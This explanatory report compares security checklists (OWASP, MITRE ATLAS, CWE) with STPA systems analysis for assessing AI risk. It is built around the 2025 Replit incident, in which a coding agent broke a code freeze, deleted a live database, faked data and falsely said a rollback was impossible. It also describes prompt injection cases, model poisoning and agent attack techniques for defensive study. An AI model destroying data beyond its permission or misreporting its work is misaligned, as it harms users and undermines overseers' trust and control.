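# When checklist-based security taxonomies help and hurt AI risk assessment

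## What are security lists and systems analysis, and why compare them?

AI risk assessment means finding out, ideally before release, how an AI system could cause harm. Many assessors use security lists, which are published, numbered sets of risks, weaknesses or attack techniques. The best known are the Top 10s of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and two catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers flaws in software and hardware. Systems analysis comes from the engineering of aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. Its practitioners start with the outcomes they want to prevent and work out how people and machines could lose control over the system. Their main method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed.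 Assessors using the two approaches look for problems in different places, and a database deletion in July 2025 shows how much those places can differ.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he was building an application for it on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want in plain language and a coding agent writes and runs the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) sets out his posts in order. On 12 July he was delighted with a quick prototype. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and did not mind. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, and then found that it had deleted his live database.

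According to SaaStr's later account, the deletion removed 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and the agent's instructions included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent ran some database queries, got empty results and then issued destructive commands. These reached the live data because development and the live site shared a database. SaaStr had not known that, or that the freeze was only a text instruction and Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. When Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds of his first request of the day.

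The agent also wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr attributes the agent's error to its lack of access to the documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

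Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the core of the story on 20 July. He wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced a refund, a postmortem and automatic separation of the development and production databases. Replit now describes that separation in its documentation as the normal arrangement. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without putting code at risk. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

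Most of the remaining detail comes from the victim and his screenshots, and not all of it is consistent. SaaStr connects Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, whereas The Register quotes his remark about them just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. The agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking" deserves the least weight, because a language model produced it when a user demanded a reason, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

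Nobody disputes that there was no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had been told to change nothing, had a task that appeared to require altering the database, and held credentials for the live system.

### Two ways to search

If someone had assessed Lemkin's set-up a week earlier using a security list, they would have checked it for known flaws. They would have asked whether a stranger could plant instructions in text that the agent read, whether the application passed visitors' input straight into database commands, and whether anyone had tampered with the packages it installed. The correct answer to each question could have been no, and the agent could still have deleted the records.

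An assessor who started from the system would have asked what SaaStr had to avoid losing, and then how control over it could fail. Who or what can delete these records? What information about the database does that person or program rely on when giving the command? What would stop a mistaken command? STPA turns such questions into a fixed procedure, and they lead towards the shared database and the unenforced freeze.

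The second assessor has the benefit of hindsight, though. SaaStr believed it had separate databases, so a diagram based on that belief would have shown two. Asking who can delete the records helps only if someone checks the answer against the real configuration.

The lists also cover this kind of event. OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications has an entry named "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly reported agent failures and flaws, applies this entry when an agent "uses a legitimate tool unsafely while remaining within its granted privileges". That description fits the deletion fairly well. Whether the entry would have led an assessor to check the database settings depends on how the assessor uses the list.

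### The basic terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Replit's agent, for example, could run database commands. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act in ways its developer did not intend, often through instructions hidden in content the model reads. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues class that case as demonstrated, since nobody documented harm to a customer, and the Replit deletion as real data loss.

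A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products. MITRE's *About CWE* defines it as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could contribute to vulnerabilities. One example is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command out of text that a visitor typed, so the visitor can write their own commands. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in a particular product, such as a search box in one version of one web shop that lets a visitor use SQL injection to read other customers' orders. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that the type of flaw has a CWE number, while the specific flaw receives a separate CVE identifier once it is publicly known. A technique, the unit of ATLAS, is a way for an attacker to reach a goal, such as planting instructions on a web page that an assistant will later read.

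Exploits and techniques presuppose an attacker. MITRE's CWE glossary defines an attacker as an actor who tries to reach behaviours or resources outside the product's intended control sphere for that actor. Replit's agent did not have to reach outside any such sphere, because it already held the credentials.

Systems analysis instead starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as the disappearance of SaaStr's executive records. *UMich Aero Lecture*, whose slides present the theory behind STPA, also counts damage to reputation and legal trouble as losses, whether the cause is inadvertent or intentional. This definition therefore covers security but doesn't require an attacker. The handbook guidance that the Eclipse Foundation reproduces adds that a statement of a loss should not mention individual components or specific causes. "Loss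 of customer data" follows this rule, but "the agent deletes the database" does not, because an analyst who starts there has already decided what will cause the loss.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. At SaaStr, one hazard was that an agent working on unfinished code could write to live data. That state could have lasted for months without harm. A separate word for it is useful because engineers can often remove a hazard even when they have no influence over the conditions that turn it into a loss. Wang and colleagues use "hazard" more narrowly, for the part of the environment that an incident report blames, which at SaaStr is the shared database.

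### Naming failures and searching for them

The same security list can be used as a taxonomy, to name and sort things, or as a checklist, to search for them. An assessor using it as a checklist goes through it entry by entry and stops searching when the list ends.

MITRE's stated aims for CWE are more modest than that. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes CWE as a common language for security weaknesses, a reference for security tools and a "common baseline standard" for identifying, mitigating and preventing weaknesses. MITRE clearly expects people to look for the listed weaknesses, but a baseline is only a minimum. Nothing in those aims implies that a product with none of the listed weaknesses is safe, so an assessor who stops at the end of the list is making that assumption themselves.

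Kumar and colleagues used OWASP's agentic Top 10 as a taxonomy to sort their catalogue of 487 records. They treat the list as a searchable index and explicitly not as a measure of severity or risk. All 451 records within the list's scope received at least one code, with an average of a little over two. The other 36, mostly perception and planning failures in systems without generative AI, were out of scope. The list therefore works very well for filing. A reader can find every documented case of tool misuse under one heading, and teams that have never met can discuss those cases in the same terms.

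Full coverage is much weaker evidence that the list helps people search for risks. Someone filing an incident already knows what happened and only has to pick the heading that fits, whereas an assessor working before the event must imagine the incident from the heading. A heading broad enough to cover hundreds of past cases may suggest nothing in particular about the system being assessed. Kumar and colleagues also caution that full coverage does not validate the sorting, since written rules alone produced the codes for 175 of the records.

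Much of the criticism of security lists is about their use as checklists. For example, the complaint that a list gives false confidence is about assessors stopping at the last entry, which they can fix by continuing to look for risks. Criticism of the taxonomy itself needs different evidence, such as failures that fit no entry or entries so broad that they exclude nothing.

### Broken parts and bad combinations

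The argument for systems analysis rests on a claim about how accidents happen. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with the older view that accidents happen when parts break. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank and corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts at normal operating pressure. Engineers can guard against such failures by using better materials, adding a barrier or installing a spare. They can also study each part separately and combine the results, provided that the parts behave in the system as they do when tested alone and do not affect one another indirectly.

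Some accidents do not fit this picture, because every part did what its specification required. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines the moment it touched the ground. The sensors on its legs that detected touchdown also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. A less expensive case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed, but it disabled all the company's cars on moving ferries, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

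The first kind of accident is a component failure and the second is an interaction failure. The distinction matters more as software takes over more of the work. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe, rather than by wearing out or breaking at random. This usually happens because the developers made a wrong assumption about the rest of the system or overlooked a state it could be in. She concludes that safety is a control problem and that component failure is one part of it.

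Systems theory calls safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts of a system interact, and no part has it alone. For example, a command that wipes a database is harmless on a scratch copy but disastrous on the live one, so nobody can tell whether it is safe by studying the command alone. Prisma, which makes database software, describes such a case in its own product. One of its commands erases a database completely so that a developer can start afresh. Older versions suggested that command whenever the database got into a state the software could not manage. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents did the same.

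The Replit deletion is a less clear-cut example. The database carried out a valid command from an account with the right permissions, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. But the agent broke an explicit instruction, which can fairly be called a component fault. A language model comes with no specification that guarantees obedience, so identifying the disobedience as the fault doesn't show how to prevent the next one. Wang and colleagues point out that a careless model, excessive authority and a misunderstood task could each explain a deletion like this, and each calls for a different fix. Masad's main remedy was to change what the agent could access. The evidence favours that choice. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the runs without one.

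MITRE's definition places a weakness in a component, which fits the leaking search box better than it fits two sound components that should never have been connected. How much this matters to an assessor depends partly on how often agents do harm with no attacker involved. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue has 81 records in which generative AI agents acted and caused real harm, and 34 of those involved no adversary. These counts include only incidents that became public, so they cannot give a failure rate, but they show that both attacks and unprovoked failures matter.

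They do not show that systems analysis would have caught the 34. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that, in every comparison, STPA had found everything the traditional methods found and more, at lower cost. That is a strong claim from the method's developers, and the traditional methods they name are fault trees and similar techniques for industrial hazards, not security lists. Eight years later, Leveson described scientific evaluations of the new tools, and comparisons with the traditional ones, as only beginning.

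## How are the OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and CWE lists made?

The way a security list is made favours some failures over others, and so affects what an assessor can find with it. OWASP's volunteers choose and rank risks mainly by vote. MITRE's staff build ATLAS from attacks that someone has carried out or demonstrated, and CWE from types of flaw that recur in software and hardware.

### OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications

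OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, in 2023, November 2024 and August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes the list as a guide to the most critical security risks facing software built on large language models, for use by developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. Each entry consists of a named risk, an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations.

The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The descriptions come mainly from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), a walk-through that Eric checked against OWASP's document.

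| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential or regulated data leaving through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Damaging actions made possible by too many functions, permissions or freedoms |
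| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, software packages or datasets from outside suppliers |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with the data that shapes the model or that it later retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use that causes outages or ruinous bills, or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but credible output that people or programs act on |
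| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other material hidden from the user |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the numerical indexes an application uses to look up documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Model output that goes unchecked into other software |

Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list. It rose three places, though, and unbounded consumption rose four.

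The entries describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a form of damage, and excessive agency is a design mistake. One incident can involve all three. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, a crafted email contained the injected instructions, the assistant's wide access let them reach sensitive information, and that information leaked.

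OWASP drew a diagram that deals with this overlap. As Eric describes it, the diagram has three rings. The outer ring holds the entry routes, the middle ring holds four amplifiers that can turn an attacker's small success into a serious one, and the centre holds three final impacts. The four amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Attacks move inwards, while defenders start at the centre by deciding which impacts the system must never suffer, then work outwards. STPA begins in much the same way, but its users name their own losses instead of starting from three impacts fixed in advance by OWASP.

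Some entries don't require an attacker. Excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", in Infosecurity Magazine's summary, and only manipulated outputs require one. The entry fits the Replit deletion well, because the agent had permission to destroy live records that it had no reason to touch. Misinformation doesn't require an attacker either. The definition of unbounded consumption does mention attackers, but Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget too.

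Some practitioners dispute the premise of the third entry. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could leave a company less secure. The word "excessive" doesn't settle the question, because an assessor still has to work out how much agency each system needs for its task.

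### How OWASP combines votes and incidents

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks purely on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, its volunteers also collected 7,714 incident records and built programs called classifiers to sort the text into categories. According to ReversingLabs, 6,639 of the records contained enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the votes more weight because they did not want a single noisy year of data to override the community's judgement.

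To illustrate the effect of such a split with invented numbers, suppose four risks each receive two scores out of 100, one from practitioners and one from the incident record.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined 75:25 | Combined 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 73.75 | 52.5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 37.5 | 55 |
| D | 35 | 20 | 31.25 | 27.5 |

Risk A scores 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10 = 73.75 and stays first despite having the fewest incidents. The incident data still lifts C above D, although voters ranked D higher. With equal weights, A would drop to third. It ranks first only when the vote carries more than about 59% of the total weight.

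Prompt injection came first in the practitioner vote for OWASP's list but twelfth in the incident record, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). RockCyber is the consultancy of Rock Lambros, who led the list with Steve Wilson. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the list.

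The final order depends on the kind of score being combined as well as the weights. A weighted average of the two ranks for prompt injection is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If that means it ranked second on both, its average is 2, and it would have taken first place. OWASP kept prompt injection at the top, so on that reading it cannot simply have averaged ranks. Checking the published order requires the underlying scores.

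#### The voters and the records

Accounts differ on how many people took part in the vote. Invicti and ReversingLabs describe hundreds of practitioners, while RockCyber says about 29 people answered the survey. These could both be true, because OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the document, and some of them may not have answered the survey. RockCyber's figure is more specific and comes from someone who helped run the project. If only about 29 people voted, a few different votes could change an entry's position on the list.

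Those voters' employers also matter more. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. All four sell security products, as does Wilson's employer, Exabeam. There is no evidence that any company steered the ranking, but people who sell or run defences against attackers may well think of attacks before wrong answers.

The incident records came from four public collections. CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV (a database for open-source software) list vulnerabilities, while AIAAIC gathers reports of harm and controversy involving AI. "Incident" is a loose term for many of the records, since a vulnerability can receive a CVE number even if no one has ever exploited it. The same flaw can also appear in all three vulnerability collections.

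The classifiers left out 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, and readers have to trust how they sorted the rest. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 incidents sorted under the 2025 edition's headings, labels each record's quality tier as curated, reviewed or automatic. With tiers like these, a sceptical reader could recompute a ranking from the better records and see whether the order changes.

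#### Is prompt injection rare because defences work?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", writing that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, the count understates the danger.

That is plausible, but a low count can't establish it. The count would be low whether attackers seldom tried or often succeeded without anyone recording it. Invicti goes too far in concluding that low incident counts mean the defences are working. OWASP also treats its two big disagreements differently. It discounts the record for prompt injection, where the count is low, and accepts it for misinformation, where the count is high. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the counts alone don't justify it.

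RockCyber's competing explanation is that prompt injection rarely fits the form of a CVE record. The model works as designed, but it acts on text that should not have been trusted. Often there is no faulty version to name and no patch to issue, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. If so, the databases would miss most injections regardless of how good the defences were.

Wilson's comments are hard to reconcile with OWASP's explanation. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the defences that keep the count down must lie mostly outside the model, for example in limits on what an assistant can access once it has been fooled. OWASP recommends this approach: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." But such limits reduce the damage from an injection without preventing it,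 so the attacks would still be succeeding, with too little effect for anyone to report.

The most direct evidence for separating these explanations would be companies' logs of attempted injections, compared with the number of exposed applications. If defences explain the low count, the logs should contain many attempts and few successes. Researchers could also put similar decoy assistants online, some with the usual protections and some without, and compare how often attacks succeed. A large difference would support OWASP. If attacks rarely succeeded even against the unprotected decoys, the defences would not be the reason for the low count.

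If RockCyber's explanation is right, prompt injection should rank higher in AIAAIC, which doesn't require a faulty software version, than in CVE. Someone could also count how many records filed under other headings began with an injection. If the classifiers gave each record only one label, they might have filed a case like Copilot's under disclosure and left it out of the injection count. The count would then be lower because of labeling, rather than anything attackers or defenders did.

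Until someone does this work, the sensible conclusion is that the incident data says little about how common prompt injection is. RockCyber reports a measure of overall agreement between the vote and the record, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two methods agreed on 60% of cases and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa would be 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. OWASP's result was also 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, a range that includes both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement. RockCyber therefore advises companies to spend first on risks where the two sources agree, and to give their own exposure data more weight than any published ranking.

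OWASP's older Top 10, for web applications, gives the two kinds of evidence the opposite priority from the LLM list. It ranks categories from data first, then reserves two of the ten places for risks that practitioners choose in a survey. Primeau (2026) explains that data describes the past, and that years can pass between the appearance of a new type of flaw and the industry's ability to test for it at scale. The web list's data comes from tested applications, so OWASP can calculate what share of them had a certain problem, such as roughly 3% for misconfiguration. The LLM list lacks such figures because incident reports don't include the total number of applications in use, so a risk can climb the ranking just because more companies have begun using the technology.

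New editions also take time to reach the people who use them. On 5 August 2026, Eric found the new list on OWASP's resources page, but the project's main page still showed the 2025 edition as the latest and had not changed a week later.

### The agentic list

OWASP first published its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The list's entries have the prefix ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative.

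| Number | Entry | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted instructions give the agent a new objective |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials it should not have or should not use for the task |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, plug-in or other agent from outside is compromised |
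| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable |
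| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended role |

OWASP says it divides its two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, such as one that summarises a document when a program asks it to. The agentic list covers models that take actions, which can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. According to Invicti, OWASP considers each list incomplete without the other.

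The same model can be a component when it drafts a database command for a programmer to read and an actor once it can run the command itself. In practice the two roles overlap, and OWASP has added cross-references from its excessive agency and unbounded consumption entries to the agentic list. OWASP had also widened the excessive agency entry in the 2025 edition, explaining that new designs were giving models more autonomy with less human oversight.

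The agentic list relies more on judgement than the 2026 LLM list does. Volunteers lead individual entries, and OWASP's project page mentions a co-lead for ASI06 and links to open meetings. The list draws on published attacks and accidents, but it was finished eight months before OWASP first compared a ranking with a large set of incidents. The order from ASI01 to ASI10 therefore reflects a view about priorities rather than measured frequency.

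Several of these entries can describe failures that involve no attacker, since an agent can misuse a tool, set off a cascade or depart from its role on its own. Others, including goal hijack and insecure communication, clearly concern adversaries. The headings also vary in how much they help an assessor find problems in advance. "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" points to the messages between agents, where an assessor can check whether the recipient verifies the sender. "Rogue Agents" names an outcome, so the assessor has to work out how it might come about.

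CyberSaint writes that security teams use both lists to test AI systems, define controls and document risk for auditors and boards. Documenting risk this way encourages people to treat the lists as checklists, because an auditor can see whether a report has a paragraph on each of ten headings much more easily than whether anyone looked beyond them.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS describes what attackers do. It grew out of a threat matrix for machine learning that MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations released in 2020, and its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The columns of the ATLAS matrix are tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages, such as getting into a system or carrying data out of it. Each tactic contains techniques, some of which divide into sub-techniques. For example, the technique LLM Prompt Injection has one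 sub-technique for instructions that the attacker types directly and another for instructions hidden in material that the model reads later.

In October 2025 MITRE ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, and it has grown since. MITRE's staff maintain it, take contributions from companies and researchers, and publish new versions several times a year, far more often than OWASP. They present it as a knowledge base for people who need to understand and prepare for attacks on AI. A red team, whose job is to attack its own company's systems, can use ATLAS to plan an exercise and report the results in terms other teams recognise.

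The case studies are the evidence behind the techniques. Some describe real incidents, such as the one in 2016 when Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, to produce abuse within a day of its launch. Others describe exercises. In PoisonGPT, researchers edited an open language model to repeat a false fact, then uploaded it to a public platform under a name that resembled a trusted developer's. Each case study breaks the attack into steps and assigns a technique to each.

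MITRE also grades how well established a technique is. A "realized" technique has been used by attackers in a real incident. A "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "feasible" one has worked in research. These grades are more useful evidence than a rank because an assessor can see why an entry is there. They also mean that somebody has to make an attack work before it can enter the catalogue. Research demonstrations let attacks enter sooner, but ATLAS will always contain more about systems that many people have tried to break than about a new design that nobody has yet attacked.

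Agents became a large part of the ATLAS catalogue in October 2025, when MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques. One of them, AI Agent Context Poisoning, covers planting material in an agent's memory or conversation so that it keeps influencing the agent. Another covers smuggling data out through the agent's own tools. A later addition, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, closely resembles what happened at SaaStr, except that ATLAS describes an adversary who makes the agent destroy the data.

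The difference affects what an assessor checks. Someone working from the technique would ask how an outsider could get instructions to the agent, and might be satisfied once those routes were closed. Those routes did not matter in Lemkin's case. The assessor might still have noticed that the agent could delete live records, since limiting that ability is also a good defence against the technique, but only while checking for ways an outsider could misuse the agent.

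### CWE

MITRE's CWE lists flaws rather than attackers' actions. Its more than 900 software and hardware entries form a hierarchy that runs from a few very broad "pillars" down through classes and bases to variants, which apply to a particular language or technology. Most practical work uses bases, which MITRE describes as mostly independent of any technology but with "sufficient details to provide specific methods for detection and prevention".

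Anyone can propose a weakness for CWE. MITRE's staff check whether an existing entry covers it, define it and place it in the hierarchy. They publish new versions of the list several times a year. Many entries include examples from CVE, and organisations that publish CVE records can include the matching CWE number. MITRE ranks its annual Top 25 most dangerous software weaknesses by how often each one appears in CVE records and how severe those cases are.

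MITRE also groups the same weaknesses in different ways for different readers. CWE-200, for example, is the exposure of sensitive information to "an actor that is not explicitly authorized" to have it. The grouping that follows OWASP's 2025 list for web applications puts CWE-200 under broken access control. The definition doesn't require the recipient to have tried to get the information, so a program that emailed a customer list to the wrong colleague would meet it.

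Only a few CWE entries are specific to AI. CWE-1039 covers image recognisers and similar systems that mishandle deliberately altered input. In 2024, MITRE added CWE-1426, on failing to check a generative model's output, and CWE-1427, on prompt injection. In 2025, it added CWE-1434, on unsafe settings for running a model.

CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", shows how well the format suits AI. It applies when a product builds a prompt from outside data so that the model can't distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. It is a base-level entry under CWE-77, command injection, which belongs to the wider class of injection flaws that includes SQL injection.

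In MITRE's example, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, using numbers supplied by the user. An attacker instead enters a number followed by an instruction to ignore everything before it and write a poem about parrots. The developer can fix this by accepting only input in the form of a CWE number.

The repair works because the application needs only two numbers from the user. An assistant that summarises email, by contrast, has to accept whatever people write, and no pattern separates a harmless message from a malicious one. Programmers have a general solution to SQL injection, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that nothing equivalent exists for prompts, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.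 Mitigations can make an attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out. Wilson said in the same article that prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection when OWASP's list began, but that the comparison had turned out to be wrong.

The phrase "improper neutralization" in CWE-1427 suggests that a proper method exists. One does exist for an application like MITRE's example, and an assessor can check whether the developer has used it. An email assistant will always have the weakness, so it is more useful to assess what an attacker could make it do. That depends on the assistant's permissions and the systems around it, which lie outside the prompt that CWE-1427 describes.

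The entry's examples also bear on RockCyber's point about missing records. One is a CVE for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, in which a prompt injection could make a server fetch data from any address the attacker chose. The flaw fitted the CVE system because it had an identifiable product and a range of affected versions. Prompt injections do get recorded when conventional software around the model is also at fault, but they are most likely to go unrecorded when the software did what its developers intended.

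The four lists differ in what they count as an entry and in what they assume goes wrong.

| List | Unit | Assumed cause | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | A named risk, which may be an attack, a design mistake or a kind of damage | Mostly an attacker; excessive agency and misinformation need none | Applications in which a language model is a component |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A named risk | An attacker for some entries; others, such as tool misuse and cascading failures, can occur without one | Applications in which a model acts through tools and memory |
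| MITRE ATLAS | A technique, grouped under the attacker's goals | Always an attacker | Attacks on AI systems that someone has observed, demonstrated or shown to be feasible |
| CWE | A weakness, at one of several levels of detail | A flaw in a product, which an attacker may later exploit | Software and hardware of all kinds, with a few entries specific to AI |

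## How does STPA look for failures, step by step?

With STPA, assessors write their own entries instead of starting from a security list written by other people. First, they name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they map who controls what. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe, and fourth, they work out what could cause each unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas teach these steps in their handbook using an airliner's wheel brakes. The example below is a coding agent with access to a database, modelled on the Replit case.

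### Safety as a problem of control

STPA is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Leveson introduced in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). An accident model is a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. Most older models describe a chain of events in which one failure causes the next, so investigators look for what failed.

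Leveson objects that investigators choose how to link the events in an accident. In 1995, an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia asked for clearance to take the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot then typed R into the flight computer instead of ROZO. R selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes that the crew asked for the Rozo approach and that the pilot then typed R, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first event led to the second. Among them are that the pilot was in a hurry, that the chart used a different identifier from the computer, and that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers. Each explanation is logically sufficient, and she argues that picking only one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash.

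The basic concept in STAMP is the constraint, a limit that the system's behaviour has to stay within. Accidents happen when constraints aren't enforced well enough. One of Leveson's examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the flow at its current level, which was far too low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had met its specification, but no constraint required enough cooling water to flow when catalyst was added.

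STAMP describes control as a loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using decision rules and a process model, which is its representation of that process's state. For a person, this is a mental model, and for ordinary software, it may be a few variables. For a language model, it is whatever the model's training and the text it has read lead it to treat as true about the process.

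Many accidents begin with an incorrect process model. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed so softly in a crosswind at Moscow that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. In the pilots' process model, the reversers would deploy as usual, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

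Leveson now defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. So STPA produces design requirements, whereas OWASP's procedure produces a ranking.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

Suppose the owner of a small business uses a coding agent to build an application that stores customer records. The agent's task, the empty query result and the written freeze come from the Replit case. The permission layer, the test runner, the snapshots and the wording of every loss, command and constraint are illustrative.

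The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they value, and turns each answer into a loss. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, do this for an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update. The privacy loss is easy to overlook in such a harmless-looking product. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and tells the user's colleagues what the appointment is for. The business owner in the database example cares about two losses:

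- **L1:** Loss of customer records.
- **L2:** Harm from decisions that rest on false records.

The next step is to identify hazards, which must be states that the system's designers can influence. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) compares the designers to a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard should describe the whole system, without naming a component or using the word "unsafe", and that a list of more than about ten hazards is usually too detailed.

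The opening example gave the hazard at SaaStr as an agent working on unfinished code that could write to live data. Under those rules, that is closer to a cause. It names the agent, so an analyst who starts there might never ask what else could change the same records. A broader wording is "live records change without the owner's approval".

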